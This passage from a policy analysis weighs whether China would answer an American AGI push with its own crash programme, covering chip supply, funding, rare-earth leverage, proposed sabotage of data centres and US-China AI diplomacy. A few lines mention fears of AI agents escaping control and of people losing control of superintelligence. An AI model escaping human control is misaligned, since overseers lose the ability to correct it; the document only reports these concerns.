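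Officials therefore recruit private companies mostly through incentives. Johnson (2025), in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, writes that the Party now treats AI as a strategic national project, and that "quasi-private" firms must align with state priorities to secure support. A laboratory that declines may miss out on subsidised computing or a friendly regulator, but it can carry on with its own plans. These incentives are enough for the AI+ initiative, but they might not be strong enough for a crash programme, which would need laboratories to drop their own plans.

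### A known target and a disputed one

Li and Yu write that past crash projects such as the Chinese bomb, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single clear goal, a person or body accountable for it, and a budget that ignored ordinary economic limits. They think China has few precedents for working this way in a market economy, so they use American examples. These are two manufacturing technology networks and the National Semiconductor Technology Center, for which the US government set aside $11 billion.

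Li and Yu derive from these a system in which an independent state body leads, companies and laboratories cooperate in long-lasting networks, and public money attracts private investors. They reject the common assumption that the system is a temporary way to catch up. This is only one academic proposal, but it resembles long-term industrial policy more than the Manhattan Project.

Most of the successes Beijing credits to the system had a known target. Johnson lists lunar missions, the Beidou satellite navigation network and the C919 airliner. Americans had landed on the Moon and built a navigation network decades earlier, and Boeing and Airbus had long sold airliners of the C919's size, so Chinese engineers knew each project was possible and roughly what the result should do. The official list leaves out failures, and the C919 still flies on engines from a French-American venture. In a June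 2024 speech to a national science conference, Xi listed lunar exploration, the space station and a new type of nuclear reactor under strategic high technology. He mentioned AI separately, among new industries that were doing well.

The nearest thing China now has to a crash programme is its effort to build its own advanced chip-making machines. The most advanced chips require a machine that prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. Officials wanted chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese contacts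 told Graylin in July 2026 that a usable domestic machine was about five years away.

Building a lithography machine is extremely difficult, but planners can divide up the work. One institute can improve the light source while another polishes mirrors, and each can measure its part against an existing machine. Planners can't divide up AGI like that because nobody knows what the parts are. China's leading scientists already disagree about the route, and laboratories could disagree even about whether a given system had reached the goal. A central body would have to choose a route early or pay for several, and a wrong choice would do more damage if it had already taken the chips away from everyone else. DeepSeek, the company most likely to lead such a programme, rose without a national plan, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) credits most of the growth in Chinese AI to private firms.

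This argument is weaker if a much larger version of today's models would be enough for AGI, because building it would then mainly require chips, electricity and engineering, which the whole-nation system handles fairly well. An American success would also show China that AGI can be built, just as Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. The system might therefore be better suited to copying an American AGI than to racing to build one first, though copying would help only if being second was still useful.

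### The parts that exist and the parts that are missing

Beijing could build on existing institutions. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab already do AI research, and the government has been reorganising its state key laboratories, which Sun Ninghui (2022) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls an important lever for the new system. In 2023 it added one for general AI, run by Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, according to *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a Chinese profile of the institute's director, Zhu Song-chun.

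A crash programme would also need money. The state's third chip investment fund had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) when it opened in 2024, which shows that the state can find large sums when it wants to. The 60 billion yuan AI fund is much smaller, and the difference suggests that the leadership thinks China is most exposed in chips.

Pooling the chips has been harder. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network that is meant to combine capacity in public and private data centres. In March 2023 Kou Gang, a professor at a big-data institute and a political adviser, complained that regional computing centres worked separately, used different software and rules, and could not shift work between provinces as demand rose and fell, according to a translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*. A network that let a small firm in Gansu rent spare capacity in Guizhou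 would solve much of Kou's problem, but it would do little for a giant training run, in which tens of thousands of chips exchange results constantly and so have to sit close together.

No single body leads China's AI work either. For the atomic bomb, the leadership set up a special commission in 1962 under Premier Zhou Enlai, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. The closest equivalent today is the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which was created in 2023 and uses the science ministry as its office. It covers every field of science and has no laboratory of its own. Several ministries, a state fund and dozens of city governments otherwise share responsibility for AI. The lack of a single leading body would be the easiest gap to close, since the leadership could appoint a commission in a day. Mao waited seven years after deciding to build the bomb before he appointed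 one, and China tested a bomb less than two years later.

The state would find it harder to gain control over people. It can already stop leading researchers from travelling abroad, and it owns part of DeepSeek. But it cannot order the staff of Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai to work in one building without taking over companies that have shareholders, customers and competing ideas. Graylin reports that central and local governments both want equity in start-ups, and that firms planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership could put them at a disadvantage there.

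The market has already consolidated somewhat. The Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on its exhibition floor in 2025, but Graylin found far fewer in July 2026. If the government wanted to combine the best laboratories, it would now have to deal with perhaps half a dozen.

### Money

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion it counted in China. These figures exaggerate the difference in resources because the index leaves out most state money and what large companies spend from their own profits.

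The gap between the largest companies' spending plans is smaller but still very wide. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. ByteDance planned about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), the Financial Times reported in December 2025. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Even with a generous allowance for Tencent and Baidu, the Chinese total is less than a tenth of the American one.

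Chinese companies would struggle to close this gap by selling shares. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion at the start of 2026, less than Tesla alone. State support would not easily replace investors either. About 80% of it comes from local governments, and 34% of the industries that receive it get it for only one year, which makes investors wary of relying on it. A crash programme would need the central government to promise money for many years and keep the promise.

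### Chips

Nobody outside the government has a reliable count of China's AI chips. The industry ministry's latest total of 2,592 exaflops of AI computing equals, on paper, about 2.6 million chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H200. The number of useful chips is certainly lower, because the total includes old and weak ones.

Estimates of Chinese production differ. An American export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The plan depended on high-speed memory, which was scarce. On paper a 910C does about four-fifths as many operations a second as Nvidia's H200, but RAND found in mid-2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models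 on Huawei hardware.

Chip imports depend on both the US and Chinese governments. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and by the end of that month Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, according to Reuters. In January Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy over 400,000 in total. But in its August 2026 forecast, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

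### One large training run

It is easier to judge these figures against a particular task. Suppose a Chinese programme wanted to match the largest published training run of 2025, that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5×10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, that engineers get 40% of that speed in practice, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

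chips needed = 5×10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶) ≈ 145,000.

No Chinese company has publicly trained a model on this scale. ChinaTalk found in October 2026 that the largest released Chinese model took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train, which would need about 5,800 chips on the same assumptions. The run in the example is 25 times as large.

One company would have had trouble getting enough chips in recent years, but several companies together could have come close. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Many were H20s, a weakened model for the Chinese market with about 30% of the H200's speed. The table counts all the chips as H20s, which gives a low estimate.

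| Source of chips | Chips | Equivalent at 10¹⁵ operations a second | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Nvidia orders, 2024 | 230,000 | 68,000 | 47% |
| ByteDance's and Tencent's orders, 2024 | 460,000 | 136,000 | 94% |
| H200s conditionally cleared for three firms, January 2026 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 2.8 times |
| Huawei's planned 910C output, 2026 | 600,000 | 480,000 | 3.3 times |
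| All AI computing in the industry ministry's count | | 2.6 million | 18 times |

*(The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. They also leave out what the companies bought in other years.)*

China as a whole could probably supply a run of this size, which would take under 6% of the official total. The cost would also be fairly low. Reuters reported an expected price of about $27,000 for an H200 in China, so 145,000 of them would cost $3.9 billion before buildings and networking, or about half of the national AI fund. Electricity would hardly be a problem. At around 200 megawatts, the run would use about half a terawatt-hour, compared with the 9,500 terawatt-hours that CSIS says China generated in 2023.

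But the chips would have to work together. Nvidia and Huawei chips run different software, and mixing them in one run is slow and difficult, so the programme would probably have to choose one make. If it chose Huawei's 910C and got 30% of the chip's rated speed, it would need about 241,000 chips. Huawei's newest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips, so the programme would also have to connect many of these systems. Graylin reports that adapting models to Chinese chips already takes a good deal of the laboratories' engineering time.

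A state programme might also lose access to the best chips. Chinese laboratories train their frontier models on Nvidia Blackwell chips held by partners abroad, and RAND mentions data centres from Mexico to Malaysia. Beijing could not move those chips into a national pool, and Washington would have good reason to cut off access to them once it knew that China had begun a crash programme. The pool would then consist largely of older and domestic chips.

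A laboratory also needs chips for much more than a single training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training of the models it released. Training runs in 2026 may be larger. A run ten times the size would take 1.45 million chips, more than half of the ministry's count. On that scale the programme would have to take chips from hospitals, factories and chatbots, a choice Beijing has so far been able to avoid.

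### Choice or scarcity

If China spreads AI through its economy because its leaders prefer to, an American crash programme could change the policy by changing their minds. If China does so because it lacks the chips for anything else, its leaders' opinions matter less than the chip supply. That supply has changed several times, which provides some evidence of how Chinese companies and officials respond.

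Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia chips as OpenAI, so a chip shortage cannot explain why none of them built an equivalent of ChatGPT. A state-backed institute in Beijing produced a series of large language models called WuDao, but companies mostly put their money into recommendations, advertising, image recognition and other profitable uses. The 2017 national plan had also promoted applications across the economy.

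After ChatGPT, Chinese companies wanted to compete at the frontier, but export controls made that harder. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and that he had never been short of money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing to next-generation research, while his own team used most of theirs just to meet customer demand. RAND found companies rationing chips and running fewer and smaller training jobs. Managers have an interest in blaming the chip shortage, but they also spent money on stockpiles, offshore data centres and, in some cases, smuggled chips, which suggests that they meant it.

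When US chips became easier to get, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. After Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks and urged firms not to buy the chip. In August the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the attempt failed and delayed the model. Chinese customs officers also at first refused to let in the 2 million H200 chips that companies had ordered. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have taken every chip it could get. Beijing accepted slower model development to give its own chipmakers a market, because it expects to need them for decades.

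The shortage of computing power explains much of what the laboratories do, but the state's approach is more a matter of choice. According to CSIS, the state believes that models built for particular industries will pay off sooner than frontier models and carry less risk of a bubble. The shortage probably made this belief easier to hold. It may also have drawn scientists towards embodied AI, which seems to need less computing.

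If China's chip supply grew a great deal, because Huawei produced more or H200s arrived in large numbers, the way Chinese laboratories used the new chips would help show whether scarcity or choice has limited their training runs. If scarcity has been the main limit, they should soon train models well above 10²⁶ operations. If they have chosen to limit their runs, most of the new chips should go to serving users, and the largest runs should grow slowly. Companies with unhappy customers would serve them first in either case, so what they did once the queues had shortened would be better evidence. The state's choice would be easier to see. It could lift the pressure to buy Chinese chips, or start to decide which laboratory got the new ones.

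An American crash programme would probably come with tighter chip controls. If a shortage of chips is the main limit on China, those controls could keep it close to its present course even if Xi became convinced that AGI was decisive. He could still order a crash programme, but he would have to take the chips for it from the rest of the economy.

### A fictional programme and a real proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues imagined such an order in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. In the story, China's leader commits to AI in mid-2026 after trying to avoid it. The state first makes the laboratories share information. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and move to a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, on the coast north of Shanghai. The collective uses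 almost half of China's AI computing power, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

The scenario gives China nearly everything it now lacks. The zone puts the chips in one place and the researchers under guard, and DeepCent leads the project. By the industry ministry's count, half of China's computing would be about 1.3 million chips, enough for nine runs like the one in the example. But the scenario covers the difficulties only briefly. Assigning old Ascends and weakened Nvidia chips in a hundred data centres to one project would not make them work as one machine, and the companies losing half their computing would still have to answer to their customers. Even with its advantages, the fictional collective stays behind its American rivals, and Chinese spies steal an American model.

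The scenario's date has also passed. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a merger or a zone, though outsiders would struggle to detect the early steps, in which laboratories share their methods.

Zhu Song-chun called for mobilisation in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. He had just joined the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but cannot make laws. He proposed that China raise AGI to the level of "two bombs, one satellite", the usual name for its Mao-era nuclear, missile and satellite programmes. That comparison is a reporter's paraphrase in a press account translated by ChinaTalk, but Zhu himself called AGI's influence "equivalent to the 'atomic bomb' in the field of information technology".

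Zhu argued that the first country to build a truly general intelligence would have the decisive advantage in technological competition, and he pointed to the $10 billion that Microsoft was expected to invest in OpenAI. He wanted the state to plan clusters of research groups, companies and funds that would keep every stage of AGI development under Chinese control. No single laboratory, deadline or budget appears in the account of his proposal. Zhu also ran an institute that stood to gain from such a plan.

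Other delegates proposed smaller measures. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, suggested pairing a large company with a research institute to make a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI". Liu Qingfeng of the voice-recognition company iFlytek asked for a public computing platform that start-ups could use. Two months later Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for using the whole-nation system in AI, according to Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023). He wanted it for breakthroughs in core technologies, and in the same speech he said that demand for applications drives AI forward.

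Zhu got a state key laboratory that year, but his later public remarks suit a crash programme less well. In March 2024 he called AGI a typical example of "new quality productive forces", a term from economic policy (CGTN, 2024). In a January 2025 interview he argued that China should explore several routes at once, such as modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data, rather than follow the American focus on data and computing. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises the interview in English. Two months later he warned of "chaotic investment" in AI, as *'Giving machines a heart'* (Cai, 2025) reports. The best-known Chinese advocate of an AGI moonshot therefore doubts the method an American programme would most likely use, so a programme on his lines might not closely resemble the American one.

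The science minister, Yin Hejun, whose ministry would probably organise much of the work, has given no public hint of a crash programme to build AGI. In a June article for *Qiushi*, *Leading the Development of Future Industries* (Yin, 2026), he quoted the Party's list of technologies that should become new sources of growth. The list includes quantum technology, fusion energy and embodied AI, but not AGI.

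## Responses other than a rival programme

Beijing has cheaper ways of dealing with an American lead than a crash programme, and it already uses several of them. Some of these options could halt the spread of AI through the Chinese economy, while others would not disrupt it. They would also differ in value if AGI gave the first state to own it a decisive advantage over all others.

### Following closely behind

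A country can let its rivals pay for discoveries and then reproduce them. Chinese laboratories read what American ones publish, hire their former employees, and learn from their models, sometimes by training on those models' answers. The follower avoids paying for most failed experiments, but it still needs good researchers and enough chips to repeat what worked.

China has the researchers. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Some of them have returned from US labs with experience that isn't in published papers. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in 2025, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI.

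Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Other estimates of the current gap are larger, such as the half-year that VandeHei's experts gave. Graylin also thinks American complaints about distillation are overdone, since laboratories everywhere learn from one another's models. He cites Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, which presented an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its own model. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to adapt, whereas American companies forbid rivals to train on the answers of their closed models.

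This method works well against companies that publish papers, sell access to their models and lose staff to competitors. It would work less well against a government crash programme, which would probably keep its best model off the market and its researchers under contract. China would then depend on spies and on just knowing that AGI could be built.

The other difficulty is that AI progress could accelerate. A four-month lag is tolerable at the present rate. If the leader's AI began to do the research itself and progress became five times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 20 months of progress at today's rate.

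Graylin does not think a short lead could be decisive. To benefit from it, he argues, the United States would have to launch an all-out surprise attack on China with an untested system, and the retaliation would be devastating. Otherwise the advantage might be gone within weeks or months. He adds that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That example is less reassuring than he suggests, because the Soviet Union ended the monopoly by completing its own crash programme.

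### Selling AI to the rest of the world

Chinese companies also compete for users outside both countries, mostly on price. Graylin reports that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones of similar quality. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, were Chinese. This ranking probably overstates how widely Chinese models are used, because the biggest American customers buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and aren't counted. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad.

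Developers can spread free models at almost no extra cost, which is part of the reason they release them, but a chip sold to Malaysia cannot serve a hospital in Anhui. Chen says domestic suppliers had less than 10% of China's AI chip market before the American controls of 2022 and nearly 50% three years later. He asks what would happen to American influence if DeepSeek and Huawei built a complete package of models, chips and applications at home and sold it to developing countries. This is conjecture, since Huawei cannot yet meet Chinese demand and its chips trail Nvidia's.

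Chen expects China to export whatever its firms have refined at home over the next two or three years, so the AI+ initiative would be the first stage of an export drive. He thinks industrial robots could follow the same path as solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices, too many factories and a surge in exports that provokes trade disputes. Those disputes would be the main drawback of this response.

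Standards might last longer than sales, because a firm can replace an AI model fairly easily but cannot easily change the rules by which its software identifies itself and exchanges data with other companies' systems. In July 2026 China's internet regulator published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America reported in DigiChina that specialists in Shanghai had discussed whether agents from different countries could work together and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. Nobody has settled these questions, and a country whose answers became the norm would make business easier for its own companies.

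Winning foreign customers would not protect China from a rival with a decisive advantage, which could presumably take those markets too. This response suits a world in which AI improves gradually and many countries have it.

### Rare earths as a lever

In 2025 Beijing showed that it could harm the United States in response to trade restrictions by using its control over the supply of rare earths. These metals go into the strong magnets in car motors, robots, missiles and hard drives, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

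On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's commerce ministry began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Licences came slowly, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. The two governments cut their tariffs that month. After further talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up licences, and the US lifted new restrictions on chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. The US decision in July to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 was also part of the bargain over magnets, according to Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary.

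Beijing went much further on 9 October, ten days after Washington had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The ministry added five more rare earths to its export controls. It also claimed control over goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It would review export licence applications case by case if they were connected with advanced chips, or with AI research that had potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

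He and Xi settled three weeks later in South Korea:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October controls for a year | Suspended the ownership rule for a year |
| Promised to buy American soybeans | Halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl |
| Kept the licensing system of April 2025 | Kept its ban on selling China the best AI chips |

Beijing had got the newest American restriction reversed and won a lower tariff, but it had not obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which mattered most for frontier AI. Trump allowed sales of the older H200 in December, but Beijing then held up deliveries, so his decision is poor evidence of what Beijing can gain with rare earths.

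In May 2026 China agreed to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*. The truce remains uneasy, but the two governments have since extended it to 10 January 2027. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that both have overused this kind of pressure, since every control invites retaliation and hurts firms and allies without giving either side a stable advantage.

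This kind of pressure also becomes less effective as other countries develop their own supplies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine, and other governments have also been funding mines and refineries. Each time Beijing applies this pressure, it gives these governments another reason to speed up that work.

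Nobody knows whether Beijing would use a rare-earth embargo against an AGI programme. The October rules show that officials had thought about chips and military AI, but the rules were a response to American trade measures. An embargo would hurt carmakers long before it hurt a crash programme. The programme would need only modest quantities, and the "DX" priority that the American commissioners wanted in 2024 could give it first claim on whatever was available. If AGI were decisive, an embargo might slow the supply of new chips and buildings over a year or two. It would be more useful to trade for access to chips or for limits on the programme itself.

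A smaller test of how China responds to US action on AI is under way. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese laboratories have been training their best models. Beijing warned the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

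### Threatening to disable the project

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They say a threatened state would sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, by open attack.

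*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotage would be much easier than defence, because frontier AI depends on large, conspicuous and fragile data centres. Each government would have little reason to try for a monopoly, knowing that the others could wreck its project. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers. The paper therefore opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI, because China would be likely to respond with sabotage.

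The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and nobody could mistake the attack. A state that wants to stop superintelligence must act beforehand, based on its own estimate of the other side's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments could make that estimate. They can count chips and watch construction, but satellite photographs wouldn't show a better algorithm. DeepSeek's rise surprised most observers in both countries. A government might miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed one had happened.

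Other critics think an attack would be ineffective or too risky. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt, among other things, that sabotage would be reliable, since a project can be rebuilt. Soon after the doctrine was proposed, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned its nuclear analogy and warned that the doctrine could be destabilising. A government that expected sabotage might hide its data centres, speed up its work, or strike first.

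An example with invented numbers illustrates how these objections affect the threat. Suppose an American monopoly would do China 100 units of harm, sabotage had a 50% chance of preventing it, and American retaliation would do 20 units of harm. Attacking would then be worthwhile only if Beijing thought it more than 40% likely that the project was about to produce a monopoly. If the Americans could rebuild quickly, so that sabotage had only a 25% chance of working, that threshold would rise to 80%. The threat might not deter Washington if Beijing would carry it out only when it was that confident.

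Supporters can reply that deterrence does not need certainty, since even a 10% chance of a Chinese attack on American data centres might make a president hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could be an alternative to racing. They also see a danger of preventive war, especially if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

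The idea that China would respond by trying to disable an American AI project is conjecture, mostly by Americans. No senior Chinese official appears to have publicly threatened to do so, and there is little published Chinese discussion of the idea. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained access to infrastructure in the United States so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. Beijing denies this. If the agencies are right, China was preparing for a conflict, probably over Taiwan, and the hacking is not evidence of how it would respond to an AGI project.

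The concern that Chinese voices do raise in public is about China's own vulnerability. After Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in spring 2026, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society observed a growing worry in Beijing that American firms would develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Preventive sabotage also fits poorly with China's nuclear doctrine. Since 1964 Beijing has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and disabling a rival's laboratory would mean attacking first, though without nuclear weapons.

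This response is meant for the case in which AGI is decisive, since Beijing would otherwise have little reason to run such risks. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese copy of an American programme, which would give Washington a target. Wang, one of the writers, is now Meta's chief AI officer and sounds more worried about the technology than about rivals. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

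### Xi's speech and China's proposals for governance

Diplomacy is the cheapest response and has the most evidence behind it. Agreed limits on the most advanced AI would restrain the United States, as the leader, more than China, and campaigning for them could win China friends among countries with no frontier laboratories. Beijing may also want limits because it fears the technology, and its speeches would be the same whatever its motives.

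Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and gave the keynote speech. Near the beginning he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" Rebecca Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina forum on the conference that this speech was the first known time he had mentioned loss of control (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. That January he had raised it as a risk of future technologies in general, in a closed Politburo session.

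Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones and called for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response. Arcesati thinks "inherent" may refer to flaws in the models themselves. But she doubts that China's leaders share the worries of foreign safety researchers, because in Chinese policy "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change of tone to China's progress. When Chinese models were far behind, officials regarded the safety of the most capable systems as a remote concern.

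China set up the Cooperation Organization in Shanghai at the same time. The NDRC published a plan for AI development cooperation that promised to share scientific resources with the Global South. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls the organisation a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She says China's earlier attempts to found institutions for governing technology have not done especially well, and she wants to see more countries join before she takes this one seriously. The organisation may appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and had no part in writing Western rules.

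Beijing says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as he put it at the APEC summit in November 2026, so limits adopted at the UN would not bind the United States, the country China most wants to restrain. China would have to seek those limits in direct talks with Washington instead.

### The AI dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

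American and Chinese officials had talked about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, without agreeing on further meetings. The new dialogue began during trade talks held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both the trade talks and the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Two days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans had suggested one before the summit, according to Mixnews, a Latvian news site. The dialogue's second session was scheduled for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

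Bessent wants to discuss with China AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November he added the testing of advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The incident channel is still mostly an intention. No public statement explains who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

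Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, officials meet regularly, but any quarrel over tariffs can disrupt it. Bessent is also in an awkward position, because he is responsible for reassuring Beijing about AI. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule of 16 November. He had therefore helped to cut off China's laboratories three days before the next summit.

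Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The two sides have described the talks on AI differently since September:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; the leaders agreed to use that term | An AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| Safety, Shenzhen | Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |
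| Military AI, Shenzhen | Bessent told CNBC that humans must always take part in military decisions | No written statement includes it |
| Chips, Shenzhen | Bessent defended the new restrictions | The official summary leaves them out |

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology.

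The understanding on military AI would be the most substantial result if it holds. Bessent said that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the understanding rests on his word, and VOA found no mention of it in either side's written statements. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with it but much vaguer, and could apply equally to a chatbot. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

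Bessent separated the understanding from the competition and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Neither side has offered to limit the size of its training runs or let the other inspect them. If AGI were decisive, a hotline might keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it would not stop either country from building AGI. Limits that could prevent that would need inspectors or some other way for each side to check on the other, and negotiators have not publicly got that far.

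### Which responses diffusion could survive

Three of the responses already accompany the AI+ initiative. The other two would put it at risk:

| Response | Evidence that China uses it | Effect on diffusion | Value if AGI were decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following closely | Strong | Supplies it with models | Depends on a short lag and a hesitant leader |
| Exporting AI | Strong for models, conjecture for a full package with chips | Adds customers; chip exports would compete with home demand | Very little |
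| Supply-chain pressure | Strong in trade disputes, conjecture for AGI | Harmless as a threat; an embargo would invite retaliation | Could buy time or concessions |
| Sabotage | Conjecture | Would probably end it | Could delay the rival, at the risk of war |
| Diplomacy | Strong | None so far | Large only with limits that each side can check |

A Chinese attack on American data centres would invite attacks on Chinese ones, which run the hospital assistants and factory agents that Beijing wants everywhere. It would also almost certainly end China's chip imports and its rental of computing abroad. A full rare-earth embargo would be less dangerous, but Washington's most likely response would again be to cut off chips and software. The embargo would also alarm the governments to which China is offering cheap AI, by showing them the risk of depending on a Chinese supplier.

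These responses can undermine one another even if China keeps spreading AI through its economy. Following closely depends on American companies staying fairly open, and threats would encourage Washington to lock them down. Diplomacy and deterrence conflict less than they seem to, because a threat of sabotage works only if the other side knows what would trigger it, and a regular AI dialogue would at least give the two governments a place to explain that. Neither government is known to have raised the subject in such talks.
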